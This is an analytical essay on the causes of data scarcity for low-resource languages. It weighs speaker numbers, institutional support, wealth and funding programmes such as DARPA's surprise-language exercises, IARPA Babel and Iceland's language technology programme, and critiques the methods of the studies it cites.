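*Requirements and Motivations of Low-Resource Speech Synthesis for Language Revitalization* (Pine, Wells and colleagues, 2022) explains why a team decided to build a synthetic voice for Kanien'kéha. Students at an adult immersion school were using a program that produced the forms of Kanien'kéha verbs, and they often asked if it could also pronounce them. The program had 247,450 forms. Recording them at 200 an hour, four hours a day, would have kept a teacher out of the classroom for about a year.

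Pine and colleagues had 24 hours of audio from the late 1990s, when five translators worked with the Canadian Bible Society to translate and record parts of the Bible. The community objected to using the voices of the dead, and only one of the speakers, Satewas, was still alive, so the team used only Satewas's recordings. They also cut passages where the speech was unusually fast or slow, the sound was faulty or the text contained foreign names, which left 3.46 hours. They do not say how many hours they removed because of the community's objection and how many through ordinary technical filtering.

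This scarcity passes the test for an institutional cause, since more data would have been available if a particular group had decided differently. But that group was the language's own speakers, and it would be wrong to call their decision neglect. Extra funding would not have made the missing recordings acceptable to use. Kanien'kéha also has only about 2,350 speakers, which the community's choice does not explain. Pine and colleagues blame Canada's residential schools and other policies of suppression for leaving most of the country's Indigenous languages with few speakers.

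The loss also mattered less than the drop from 24 hours suggests. Pine and colleagues built voices for three Indigenous languages using between 25 minutes and 3.46 hours of speech. Teachers and learners found the results acceptable in the two languages the team could test with listeners. The students had asked only to hear verbs, which requires far less speech than a general-purpose voice assistant would.

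Pine and colleagues did not release the recordings, because they think communities should control their own data and any models trained on it. Counts of public corpora omit such recordings, so a language could remain "low-resource" in every index based on those counts while its speakers have the data they want.

A community can control its language data and still collect a lot of it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, organised a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, the broadcaster is the data's guardian instead of its owner. Outsiders must ask permission to use the data, and any benefits should return to Māori people. People may have contributed so much partly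 because they trusted the organisation that would keep their recordings.

Two African licences are designed to give local developers easier access to data than richer users get. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from a project at the University of Pretoria, lets users in developing countries share and adapt a dataset on generous terms, while users in wealthier countries are expected to give something back. The Esethu licence, first used for a collection of isiXhosa speech, lets African organisations use the data freely, while companies from elsewhere pay fees meant to fund more data.

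These licences address the objection that a company with thousands of graphics processors can profit from ordinary open data far more than the people who recorded it. But a company that must negotiate over one language may leave it out of its model, and a community may struggle to prove that a company used its recordings without permission. Speakers might reasonably accept a worse commercial product in exchange for control, but they should make that choice themselves, knowing the drawbacks.

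### Languages with tens of millions of speakers

Bird's argument is strongest for small communities whose members also speak a more widely used language. A Kunwinjku speaker can probably read a government form in English, or ask a relative who can, instead of relying on machine translation. A Bengali speaker may have neither option, and wanting to dictate a message in Bengali is not Eurocentric.

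Bird would allow "low-resource" for languages such as Tamil and Bengali, which by his definitions are standardised and suited to the usual technologies, but would drop it for Cree. He quotes Kuhn's remark that it is "ridiculous" to use the same term for Tamil, with 75 million mostly literate speakers and a written tradition thousands of years old, and Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few texts. Pirinen, who also criticises the term, would rather keep it for nearly the opposite group, small languages with no data.

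Governments and companies in Asia have acted as if speakers of large languages want the usual services. The Indian government was building a translation system called Bhashini at a time when NLP software served few of the country's 22 official languages (World Economic Forum, 2024). In Indonesia, the telecoms operator Indosat and the technology company GoTo were developing a large language model together for Indonesian and five other local languages, including Javanese and Balinese, according to Fortune (2025). A telecoms company's investment is only indirect evidence of what Javanese speakers want, but there is little reason to assume that they want less from their phones than Icelanders do.

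Roy and Roy complain that institutions neglect research on Bengali, which is nearly the opposite of Bird's complaint about researchers arriving in Arnhem Land with a grant. Both can be right, because Bengali has universities and newspapers that could use the money, while nobody in Arnhem Land had asked for a corpus.

*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, by Adebara and Abdul-Mageed, calls for more literacy teaching. Bird and Yibarbuk cite this call as an example of a Eurocentric position that begins from institutional languages. Their criticism seems misplaced for Yorùbá and Hausa, which already have a written literature. A child who fails examinations in English could benefit from schooling in either language, even if no one ever trains a model on the resulting text. The criticism is stronger for the hundreds of smaller languages in Nigeria, whose speakers may not want outsiders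 to standardise their spelling for the sake of software.

Mandinka is harder to classify because it is mainly oral, like Bird's local languages, but has far more speakers than most of them. Bird's advice to support contact languages helps only those Mandinka speakers who know French, English or another well-supported language. A Mandinka speech recogniser could be useful to the rest, even if nobody ever wrote the language. Choosing between the two approaches would require knowing how many Mandinka speakers don't speak a contact language well, and asking them what they want to use a phone for.

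In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues take a position between Bird's and the call for more data. They warn that neglected languages may be at greater risk of dying out, and that their speakers suffer when technology fails them. But they also warn that rushing to include these languages can lead to exploitative data collection and tools nobody needs.

Speakers of large languages face those risks too. Chenai Chair, in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), asks whether the people whose languages are in the datasets are the ones building the technology. Better speech recognition can help states and companies monitor what people say, and some countries that are gathering data still have weak data-protection laws. Favouring certain languages can also worsen political tensions. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*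 criticises most governments and companies for treating the problem as one of coverage when it is also one of control. Bird has also shifted his criticism from researchers who collect data to the large AI companies, which he accuses in a 2026 ACL paper of worsening several global crises.

Community control is harder to organise when a language has many speakers. Bird acknowledges that even people in a small community do not all agree. Te Hiku Media can answer to the Māori communities it serves, but no comparable body could give or refuse consent for more than 50 million Yorùbá speakers. A Lagos newspaper or radio station can decide who may use its own archive, but it cannot refuse the use of Yorùbá on behalf of everyone who speaks it.

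## Do speaker numbers or institutions better predict how much data a language has?

If languages have little data mainly because few people speak them, speaker numbers should account for most of the differences in how much data languages have. If institutions are the main cause, languages with the same number of speakers should have widely different amounts of data, and official status, policy and public money should explain much of that difference.

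Wealth could increase the amount of data in a language through institutions, since a rich government can pay for schools, archives and research. But rich people can also buy computers and write online without the government's help. So if languages with richer speakers have more data, the number of speakers is not the only cause, but the difference does not necessarily come from institutions.

Studies so far suggest that both population and institutions matter. Speaker numbers predict resources moderately well but leave most of the variation unexplained. Among languages of similar size, those that schools and governments use are several times more likely to have a Wikipedia edition or a dataset. Scores on Massoud and Ahmadi's index, ABAQUS, also correlated about equally with speaker numbers (0.456) and with EGIDS levels (−0.445), where a higher level means lower vitality.

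### Speakers and money as predictors of research

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well technology serves the world's speakers. They define the "utility" of a technology in a language as its performance there divided by the best possible performance. Where nobody knows the best possible performance, they use the best result in any language. "Demand" is the language's share of the world's need for the technology:

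*d* = *n*^τ / (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

Here *n* is the number of speakers. Demand is proportional to *n* when τ is 1 and the same for every language when τ is 0. Multiplying each language's demand by its utility and adding the results gives a global score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the world had only two languages, one with 90 million speakers and a utility of 0.8, and the other with 10 million speakers and a utility of 0.2. The global score would be 0.74 if every speaker counted equally, but 0.5 if every language did. For translation from English, the real scores were 0.25 when weighted by speakers and about 0.005 when languages were weighted equally, because published results covered only about 100 languages.

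These scores show how unequal the technology is but not why. For that, Blasi and colleagues counted how many papers in the ACL's archive mentioned each language. They then tested whether the number of users or the users' share of gross domestic product (GDP) better predicted the count. They scored each model on how well it predicted a language's count from the other languages, with higher scores being better:

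| What the model uses | Score relative to the best model |
|---|---|
| GDP | 0 |
| Number of users | −69.8 |
| Neither | −437.1 |

The advantage of GDP over the number of users is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the number of users alone achieved 84% of the improvement that GDP did. Blasi and colleagues therefore understate how much the number of users predicts when they suggest that the economic power of a language's users, rather than their number, drives the development of technology.

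A language's GDP in this comparison is its number of speakers multiplied by the average income in their country. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, for example, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This assumes that Nahuatl speakers earn as much as other Mexicans, and the same assumption probably overstates the income of many minorities. GDP was the best predictor, but it already includes the number of speakers. The result therefore means that counting richer speakers more heavily improves the prediction. It doesn't show how much income matters separately from population, and the comparison didn't include official status.

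Some differences are still too large for population to explain. Blasi and colleagues estimated a potential demand of 232.8 million people for translation between Bengali and English, but found only two published results for translation from Bengali and none for translation into it. For Romanian, with 16.8 million people, they found 13 results for translation from the language and 11 for translation into it.

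They also found that papers covering more languages did not receive more citations, so a researcher who adds Bengali to an English study does extra work for no measurable gain in citations. This supports Roy and Roy's view that ordinary academic incentives can leave a language understudied without anyone deciding to neglect it.

### Counting models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets and tag them with the languages they cover. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages, using copies of the site archived each December from 2020 to 2025. They included any living or extinct language for which they could find a location and at least one recorded word.

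They point out that a model on the site is evidence that somebody made an effort, but the model may not work. The number of models is also a poor measure of the amount of data. Developers can build thousands of English models from the same text, so English could have 1,000 times as many models as Igbo without having 1,000 times as much text.

Occhini and colleagues compared the logarithm of the number of models with the logarithm of the number of speakers and found a slope of 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers has, on average, only about twice as many models. Speaker numbers accounted for about 30% of the variation (*R*² = 0.304), and still 26% without the 20 most spoken languages.

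On these figures, population explains less than a third of the differences, but the regression covers only 1,732 of the 6,003 languages because it leaves out every language with no model. This probably makes population look less important than it is. Suppose one in ten languages with 1,000 speakers has a model, while nearly every language with ten million speakers has several. The regression would include only that tenth of the small languages, so small languages would look better supplied than they are.

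Systems that cover many languages have a similar effect, since a single release such as Meta's Omnilingual MT can add one model each to the counts for a language with 5,000 speakers and a language with 50 million. Occhini and colleagues checked whether including multilingual models made development look less concentrated than it is. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has the same number of models and 1 when a single language has them all. It rose from 0.910 to 0.966 when they counted only single-language models, so development is even more unequal than the full count suggests. But this check doesn't show how closely the number of single-language models follows population.

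Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Even with its shallow slope, the regression predicts nearly five times as many for Igbo. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian, in Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model.

Any regression will have some languages far below the line, but here they cluster by region. The languages with over a million speakers and unusually few models are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while those with unusually many for their size are overwhelmingly European. Finnish, Ingrian and three Saami languages are among the smallest languages with the highest model counts. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages but do not test the explanation against spending.

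Wu Chinese also has only 10 models for about 80 million speakers. Poverty is an unlikely reason, because Wu is spoken in and around Shanghai, one of the richest parts of China. Its speakers learn to read and write standard Chinese at school, and much of what they write therefore becomes data for Chinese instead of Wu. This supports an explanation based on policy, although some Wu speakers may prefer to write the standard language.

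Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have many models too, though hardly anyone speaks them. They have long academic traditions and plenty of text that is out of copyright. Developers' tastes also play a part. In May 2013 Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, an invented language from *Star Trek*, at a time when Igbo had none.

### The break near rank 116

Occhini and colleagues also ranked languages by their number of models. Among the top languages, a language ranked twice as far down the list as another has a little over half as many models. The decline becomes steeper at about rank 116, which is Maithili, a language spoken in India and Nepal. Beyond that point, a language ranked twice as far down has less than a third as many.

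Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of states or international bodies. Occhini and colleagues placed the break where two straight lines best fitted the curve, without using official status, so the match is some evidence that institutional support matters. But official languages also tend to have many speakers. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many official languages fall below the break, and whether unofficial languages have less data than official ones with similar numbers of speakers. Maithili itself has constitutional recognition in India, so the break does not cleanly separate recognised from unrecognised languages.

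A second count, of test sets mentioned in the ACL's archive, shows a similar concentration. A language's chance of having at least one benchmark falls below 50% at rank 196. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Hugging Face, but researchers and developers may both choose languages for the same reasons, including the number of speakers.

English has about ten times as many models as the pattern among other languages would predict. It gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four on average. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the gap is growing exponentially. The absolute gap is certainly growing, but it would also grow if every language's count rose by the same percentage, so these two figures alone don't show whether Kuanyama is falling behind in relative terms.

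### Languages of similar size

The clearest comparison holds population roughly constant. Ethnologue classes languages by size and by vitality. "Institutional" languages have a role in schools, government or other settings beyond the home and community. "Stable" languages do not, but children still learn them. Ranathunga and de Silva's *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* reports how many languages in each class had a Wikipedia edition in late 2021, and how many had a dataset on Hugging Face:

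| Size and status | Languages | With a Wikipedia | With a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, institutional | 217 | 67% | 56% |
| Large, stable | 133 | 18% | 7% |
| Mid-sized, institutional | 208 | 22% | 13% |
| Mid-sized, stable | 1,700 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, institutional | 28 | 4% | 4% |
| Small, stable | 1,168 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Large institutional languages were almost four times as likely as large stable ones to have a Wikipedia, and eight times as likely to have a dataset. A mid-sized language with institutional support was slightly more likely to have a Wikipedia than a large language without it. Population also matters, since large institutional languages were three times as likely as mid-sized ones to have a Wikipedia.

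This is the strongest evidence here for the institutional view, but it does not fully control for population. The large institutional class includes Mandarin and Spanish, so its languages probably have more speakers on average than the large stable languages. Institutional status may be a result of a written tradition as well as a cause of it. A government can more easily adopt a language that already has newspapers and a settled spelling, and such a language would probably have had more data anyway.

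European languages have an advantage even within these classes. Ranathunga and de Silva looked at two widely used multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. Of the languages the two models covered that were not both large and institutional, 75% were European and the rest were Asian. Of the large institutional languages that both models left out, 51% were African. Neither population nor institutional status can easily explain why these African languages were missing. Google trained mBERT on Wikipedia and Facebook trained XLM-R on web pages, so a shortage of online text is one possible reason.

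### Does wealth add anything?

Occhini and colleagues built a Language AI Readiness Index, called EQUATE, to show where developing language technology is feasible. It combines 29 features in three groups: AI resources, such as existing datasets and web text; digital infrastructure, such as internet access; and socio-economic conditions, such as income and education. They set the weights after surveying experts, who ranked a language's institutional status first among socio-economic factors, its number of speakers second and GDP sixth. The index does not measure whether speakers want the technology.

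Of the languages it rates as having the foundations for language technology, 597 had fewer than three models or other tools. Most of these languages are in Africa and Asia. This gap suggests that some languages have less technology than local conditions would allow, but it does not show who should have acted.

To test whether living conditions predict how much technology a language has, Occhini and colleagues condensed 24 of the measures into two scores. One mainly reflects human development, education and internet use, and the other mainly reflects AI resources. Both scores helped predict the number of models in a regression that allowed for differences between language families, countries and world regions. So, of two languages with similar AI resources, the one in a richer and better-connected place tends to have more models.

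In a second analysis, Occhini and colleagues considered the individual measures one at a time and kept those that most improved the prediction. Four had statistically significant effects: the existence of a Bible translation, the number of speakers, the amount of text in a large collection of parallel corpora, and the amount of speech in another collection. Institutional status and measures of income did not. Occhini and colleagues prefer the first analysis because it fitted the data better, but it does not prove that wealth matters more than population, because it compared wealth with AI resources rather than with the number of speakers.

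The second analysis is also weak evidence against institutions. If official status leads a government to translate its laws, and those translations enter a corpus, then status affects the number of models through the corpus. Controlling for corpus size removes most of that effect from the estimate for official status. The Bible result is also hard to interpret, because missions are institutions, but a language with a Bible may also gain models simply because developers can easily include it.

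Being spoken in a rich country does not guarantee that a language has models. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. Occhini and colleagues note that languages without models also cluster in California and Queensland, where they average about 50 speakers. Their small populations are an obvious explanation for the lack of models today, although governments' past treatment of Indigenous people helps explain why so few speakers remain. The index assigns each language the income and schooling of the region around its location on a map, so it may overstate the prosperity of a Californian language's speakers.

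Wealth can affect how much text a language has online, even when no institution chooses between languages. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) in the World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development*, reports that a monthly mobile package with five gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of an average person's budget in low-income countries. Fewer than 5% of people in those countries had basic digital skills in 2023. People who can't afford internet access won't write much online in any language.

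Mahler and colleagues also report that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Other languages of rich countries have substantial datasets, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have far less data. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), this is true even of some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers. Speaker numbers therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Many people who write English online learnt it as a second language, so the share of English also reflects their choices and schooling.

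### AI use in countries whose languages have little data

Low AI use may be one consequence of scarce language data. The Microsoft study *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared AI use in 147 countries and economies, classifying each by the data available in its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language had little data, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

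These countries also tend to be poorer, so Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. The gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so these other differences could account for about four-fifths of it. The remaining 2.1 points, which Misra and colleagues attribute to language, still equal about 20% of the level of use in these countries.

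That estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the three alternative methods gave intervals that just included zero. The comparison also relied on the equivalent of only about 21 countries with better-resourced languages, because few such countries resembled the other group in income and infrastructure. Misra and colleagues did not control for education or literacy, which could each affect both online writing and AI use.

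Some of the country labels are questionable. Misra and colleagues put Indonesian among languages with a moderate amount of data, but label Indonesia as a country whose language has little. They place Nigeria in the highest group because of English, although many Nigerians do not speak English well. They place Iceland in the lowest group, although Icelandic is one of the best-supported small languages. They say that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps. The labels may therefore not have created the result, but they make it harder to interpret.

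Misra and colleagues studied whether a lack of data reduces AI use, not why the data is missing. Their study is still relevant because people who find AI useless in their own language may use it in English instead, and so produce less text in their own language that could improve later models. They found no clear change in the gap from 2024 to 2025, but one year is too short to tell whether this is happening.

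### The size of the "Invisible Giants"

Khanna and Li tried to measure the mismatch between a language's strength in daily life and its presence online. Their vitality score combines the number of first-language speakers with EGIDS. Their digitality score combines the language's presence in web pages, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and an archive catalogue. They subtract vitality from digitality, so a negative result means a language is less present online than its vitality would suggest.

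They then divided 7,613 languages into four groups:

| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

Khanna and Li say "high" means above the median. But the two high-vitality groups add up to 60% of languages, and no more than half can be above the median. Their description of the plot suggests they may have divided each scale at zero, which would be the average. Either way, a high score does not imply a large population.

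Most of the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants can't have the millions of speakers that Khanna and Li describe, as Hedderich and colleagues' count of large languages implied. Ethnologue's *Summary by language size*, from 2017, gives a higher count of 397 languages with at least a million first-language speakers. Even if all of them were Invisible Giants, about four-fifths of the group would still have fewer than a million. About half of all languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers, so a language can be larger than most and still be very small.

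Low-resource languages as a whole are not evidence that population is unimportant, because most of them have too few speakers to write large amounts of text. Some, such as Chittagonian, do have millions of speakers and very little technology, and anyone who wants to help the most people could reasonably start with them.

Subtracting vitality from digitality causes a further problem. When two measures are only partly related, cases with an extreme value on one tend to be less extreme on the other. If the correlation between vitality and digitality were 0.5, a language two standard deviations above average in vitality would typically be only one above average in digitality. The subtraction would give −1, which looks like underrepresentation, even though the language has the online presence one would predict from its vitality. A regression like that of Occhini and colleagues avoids this by comparing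 each language with the prediction.

Khanna and Li's map shows that languages in much of Africa are less present online than their vitality would suggest, while those in much of Europe are more present. They interpret this as a continuation of colonial hierarchies. Occhini and colleagues found a similar geographic pattern with a different method, so the pattern is probably real. But Khanna and Li did not test colonial history against income, literacy or official status, which also differ between Europe and Africa. Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, is among those with the fewest models in Occhini and colleagues' count. Italy occupied Ethiopia for only about five years, so poverty and Ethiopia's own language policies are more likely explanations.

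### What the unexplained variation may contain

If speaker numbers account for 30% of the variation in models, the other 70% can't all be attributed to institutions. It includes the effects of everything the regression left out, such as literacy, developers' preferences and the lack of a standard spelling, as well as errors in the data. For example, Occhini and colleagues give Hakka about 80 million speakers, while Ethnologue's 2017 figure was 47.8 million. Such errors weaken the measured relationship between speakers and models even if the real relationship is strong.

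Some of the variation that speaker numbers explain may also be due to institutions, because official status and population are related. Suppose speaker numbers alone explained 30% of the variation in data, official status alone explained 35%, and the two together explained 45%. Adding official status to speaker numbers would explain another 15 percentage points, and adding speaker numbers to official status would explain another 10. The remaining 20 points could be attributed to either. A large population may have led a government to make the language official, or official status may have come first and attracted more speakers.

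Neither Blasi and colleagues' GDP comparison nor Occhini and colleagues' regression on speakers divides the variation in this way. A better test would follow languages whose status changed. Mali's 2023 constitution, for example, made 13 national languages official, including Bambara. Researchers could compare how fast text and recordings grew before and after 2023 in Bambara and in Dioula, a close relative in Ivory Coast, where French is still the only official language. They would have to wait a few years for new schoolbooks and government documents, and check that Mali had produced them.

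## Does funding produce data?

The effect on Bambara of its official status under Mali's constitution will not be clear for years. Funding programmes offer a quicker test, because they have a starting date, a list of languages and sometimes a published budget. If a language had little data before a programme and much more afterwards, the money may be the reason. But funders do not choose languages at random, and a language that attracts a grant may have been about to gain data anyway.

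### Cebuano and Hindi in 2003

On 5 March 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, named Cebuano as the target of its first "surprise language" exercise. Research teams had ten days to gather data and build whatever software they could, according to *Surprise Languages* (Oard, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019). DARPA wanted to know how fast researchers could prepare for a language that the government suddenly needed, for example after a natural disaster.

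Cebuano is one of the largest languages of the Philippines, but it seemed to have almost no data. Strassel, Maxwell and Cieri (2003) report in *Linguistic Resource Creation for Research and Technology Development* that a few hours of searching had turned up a Bible, some printed dictionaries and grammars, and a news archive with fewer than 10,000 words of Cebuano. Once the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania began coordinating a collection exercise, eight linguists and programmers there found 250,000 words of news in eight hours. They also found four machine-readable dictionaries, one with about 24,000 entries.

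All of that text was already online. The earlier searches had combined the word "Cebuano" with English words such as "dictionary", so they missed pages that called the language Bisayan or Visayan. This time the team searched for the Cebuano words for "this" and "that", which it took from the pages it already had. About 64 hours of skilled work increased the known news text at least 25-fold.

In June DARPA gave the teams a month to do the same for Hindi. By the end of the two exercises they had these resources:

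| Resource | Cebuano | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 250,000 words | Over 100 million words |
| Text with a translation | 130,000 words | Over 5 million words |
| Dictionary entries | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Text with names labelled | 10,000 words | 430,000 words |
| Documents labelled by topic | None | Over 2,200 |

Hindi text was easy to find but hard to use because nearly every Hindi news site used its own font with its own character codes. The Indian parliament's site required five fonts. Programmers spent much of the month converting text to Unicode. The teams also hired Hindi speakers to label names and topics, and paid agencies an average of 28 cents a word to translate news. They skipped many of their usual quality checks to meet the deadline.

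At first, only the participating teams could use the processed files. Much of the text belonged to commercial publishers, and Strassel and colleagues thought that fair use covered only the exercise itself. LDC therefore put the files behind a password while it negotiated wider rights.

The Cebuano result holds beyond the early web. *Connecting Language Technologies with Rich, Diverse Data Sources Covering Thousands of Languages* (van Esch, Ritchie and colleagues, 2024) reports that usable sources exist for many thousands of languages, contrary to what most people in the field believe. Some of the shortage therefore exists because too few people are paid to look for data.

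### How American agencies chose languages

Before the exercise, LDC had begun to survey the roughly 320 languages that have at least a million native speakers each and together account for about 80% of the world's population. One of the survey's first questions was whether people write the language. Mandinka has enough speakers to qualify, but it would have been an unlikely choice because its literacy rate is below 1%.

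Later programmes used similar criteria. In *Selection Criteria for Low Resource Language Programs*, Cieri, Maxwell and colleagues (2016) describe five American programmes that they had supplied with data or advice. Nearly all the languages chosen were official languages of a country or province (EGIDS level 1 or 2), and none was threatened. Cieri and colleagues also define a low-resource language as one with little data relative to its international importance, so a language with 300 speakers and no data might not count.

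All five programmes checked how much data a language already had. With too little, a project could get stuck collecting text and never reach the research, while with too much, the results might not apply to other languages. REFLEX, which aimed to create basic technology for less commonly taught languages, included Thai and Urdu because plenty of digital text existed, and Amazigh, Guarani and Maguindanao because little did. It also included Tamil, Yorùbá and others partly because existing collaborations would make them cheaper to work on.

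Advisers to the 2003 exercise also considered whether a language's speakers knew a more widely spoken one. Cieri and colleagues think this helps explain why technology for Neapolitan and Sicilian developed slowly. Multiplying the number of speakers by income per head puts both languages ahead of Vietnamese and Yorùbá, but most Neapolitan and Sicilian speakers also know Italian, and important news from Italy will probably appear in Italian.

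These criteria make it hard to measure how much data the funding produced. The agencies chose languages with many speakers, official status and some existing text, so the chosen languages would have more data than a random sample even without the funding. Comparing them with languages that the agencies nearly chose would be fairer.

Quechua, for example, was not a viable choice for the 2003 exercise because its web presence was then little more than a few sites with Bible passages. By 2016 the Quechuan languages had a fairly substantial presence online, including newscasts on YouTube. Other funders may have paid for some of that, but this American programme did not. Hindi also gained a great deal of data after 2003, and some of it would presumably have appeared without DARPA.

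The most impressive successes that Cieri and colleagues report are Chinese and Arabic, which they describe as "terribly under-resourced at the turn of the millennium". They credit the change to TIDES, the DARPA programme behind the surprise exercises, and to similar programmes. Three of the four authors worked at LDC, which supplied the data, so they knew the programmes well but were also judging their own employer's work. Their claim is more convincing for labelled data and test sets, which people rarely produce without being paid, than for ordinary text, which huge numbers of Chinese and Arabic speakers started writing online in the same years.

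### Babel, LORELEI and the intelligence agencies

Babel shows more clearly that money can create data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2011 to develop software that could search recorded phone calls for a given word in almost any language. Rubino writes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that researchers received between 40 and 80 hours of transcribed speech in each language at the start. That comes to between 1,040 and 2,080 hours across all 26 languages.

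IARPA chose the languages partly for their variety of sounds, grammar and scripts. It also considered how many native speakers each language had, how good the phone lines were, whether transcribers were available, and whether the region was stable enough to collect recordings safely. It strongly preferred languages that nobody on the research teams spoke, because it wanted methods that would work without a speaker on the team.

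Javanese was one of the 26. ISLRN's *IARPA Babel Javanese Language Pack IARPA-babel402b-v1.0b* (2020), an entry in a registry of language resources, describes about 204 hours of telephone speech with transcripts, which the company Appen collected in 2014 and 2015. So Javanese had enough willing speakers, working phones and competent transcribers for a large speech corpus, but had lacked a customer to pay for one. This customer wanted to search phone calls, and the recordings did not add to the Javanese prose on the web, which is what a language model mostly learns from.

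Researchers can still get the Babel collections through LDC, but programmes like this can be slow to share their data. The registry entry for the Javanese recordings dates from five years after Appen finished collecting them. IARPA began a successor, MATERIAL, in 2017, and LDC lists MATERIAL's Georgian and Kazakh collections among its 2025 releases.

A security agency may also be satisfied with software that speakers would find useless, because an analyst searching thousands of calls can tolerate more errors than a farmer dictating a message. In Babel's last phase, IARPA required systems to get no more than 50% of words wrong. Ignoring differences in the recordings, the best Bambara recogniser would have met that target, with 47.5% wrong. Yet *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* puts the usual error rate for well-resourced languages at 5% to 15% and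 concludes that no current Bambara system is ready for production.

With LORELEI, a later programme, DARPA tried to avoid paying for so much data. DARPA's *Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents* explains that existing methods could take several years and "tens of millions of dollars per language", mostly for translated or transcribed corpora. The agency wanted tools that could draw on related languages and start giving useful information within 24 hours of an emergency.

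LORELEI was still expensive. Slator's *DARPA Doles Out Millions to Academia and Vendors to Translate Any Language* reported seven first-phase contracts worth nearly $26 million in total. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $25.6 million for 2017, $28.7 million for 2018 and a request for $13.9 million for 2019, about $68 million in total.

The agency planned data for 35 languages, 12 to simulate emergencies and 23 chosen to represent many types of language (Strassel and Tracey, 2016). The survey *Low resource Languages* counts annotated corpora for 34 languages from LORELEI, compared with 13 from REFLEX. Three years of spending comes to $2 million for each of the 34 languages, but that money also paid for algorithms and software for analysts.

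### Iceland's programme

Iceland's government had a different reason to pay, since it was acting for its own citizens. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019-2023* (2020) describes the number of native speakers, about 350,000, as almost negligible in market terms. The government decided in 2017 to fund a five-year programme, and a consortium of universities, associations and companies began work in October 2019. *The European Language Technology Landscape in 2020* (2020) puts the budget at about €17 million, of which €13.5 million came from the government and €3.5 million from industry. *The Icelandic Language in the Digital Age* (Rögnvaldsson, 2022) puts it at about €20 million.

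The programme published everything it made under open licences, and anyone can download it free from CLARIN-IS, the Icelandic branch of a European research network. Icelandic had hardly any technological support in 2012. After the programme ended in 2023, the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education's *Language Technology Programme for Iceland* (2024) judged the country better equipped than most other small language areas. A government has an interest in praising its own programme, but others can check the corpora and software.

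But this money cannot explain why Icelandic had so much more text than Javanese. By 2020, when the consortium had barely started, 98% of Icelandic households were online, more than 68,000 websites had addresses ending in .is, and Icelanders mostly used Icelandic on social media. The programme added software and labelled data to a language that already had plenty of text. That text came from Icelanders who had learnt to write Icelandic at school and had newspapers and websites to write for.

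The €20 million programme cost about €57 per speaker. The same sum would come to about 29 cents for each of the 69 million speakers of Javanese. Because the cost per speaker is so much lower for a large language, cost is a weaker excuse for its lack of data. But Indonesia's official language is Indonesian, so no national government has the same reason to fund Javanese that Iceland's has to fund Icelandic.

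A fair comparison for Icelandic is hard to find. South Tyrolean German has about 300,000 speakers and no programme on this scale, but its speakers write standard German. Latvian has several times as many speakers as Icelandic, and Latvia had no dedicated language technology programme in 2020, though a state research programme on the Latvian language provided some support. The European Union also translates its laws into Latvian, which creates parallel data whether or not Latvia funds language technology.

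Iceland's second government plan suggests that producing data was easier than getting people to use it. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* promises much more promotion of the existing tools to businesses and the public, and efforts to interest foreign technology companies in Icelandic. It also sets aside at least 100 million krónur a year, very roughly €700,000, to keep developing the core projects. The isiZulu spellcheckers showed that software needs this kind of continuing support.

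Even after all this, Icelandic is still called low-resource. In January 2026 an Icelandic project won about six million krónur from a Microsoft scheme for "so-called low-resource languages", the University of Iceland reported.

### Basque, Lithuanian and Italian

Basque also suggests that public support matters, although the cost of that support is harder to estimate. Cieri and colleagues compared an assessment of European languages' resources with each language's "gross language product", the number of speakers multiplied by income, which also put Neapolitan ahead of Yorùbá. Lithuanian had a higher product than Basque, Serbian and Estonian, but fewer resources than any of them. Official national status can't explain Basque's lead over Lithuanian, because Lithuania is an independent country and the Basque Country is not. Massoud and Ahmadi credit dedicated work by Basque institutions and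 communities, which fits better.

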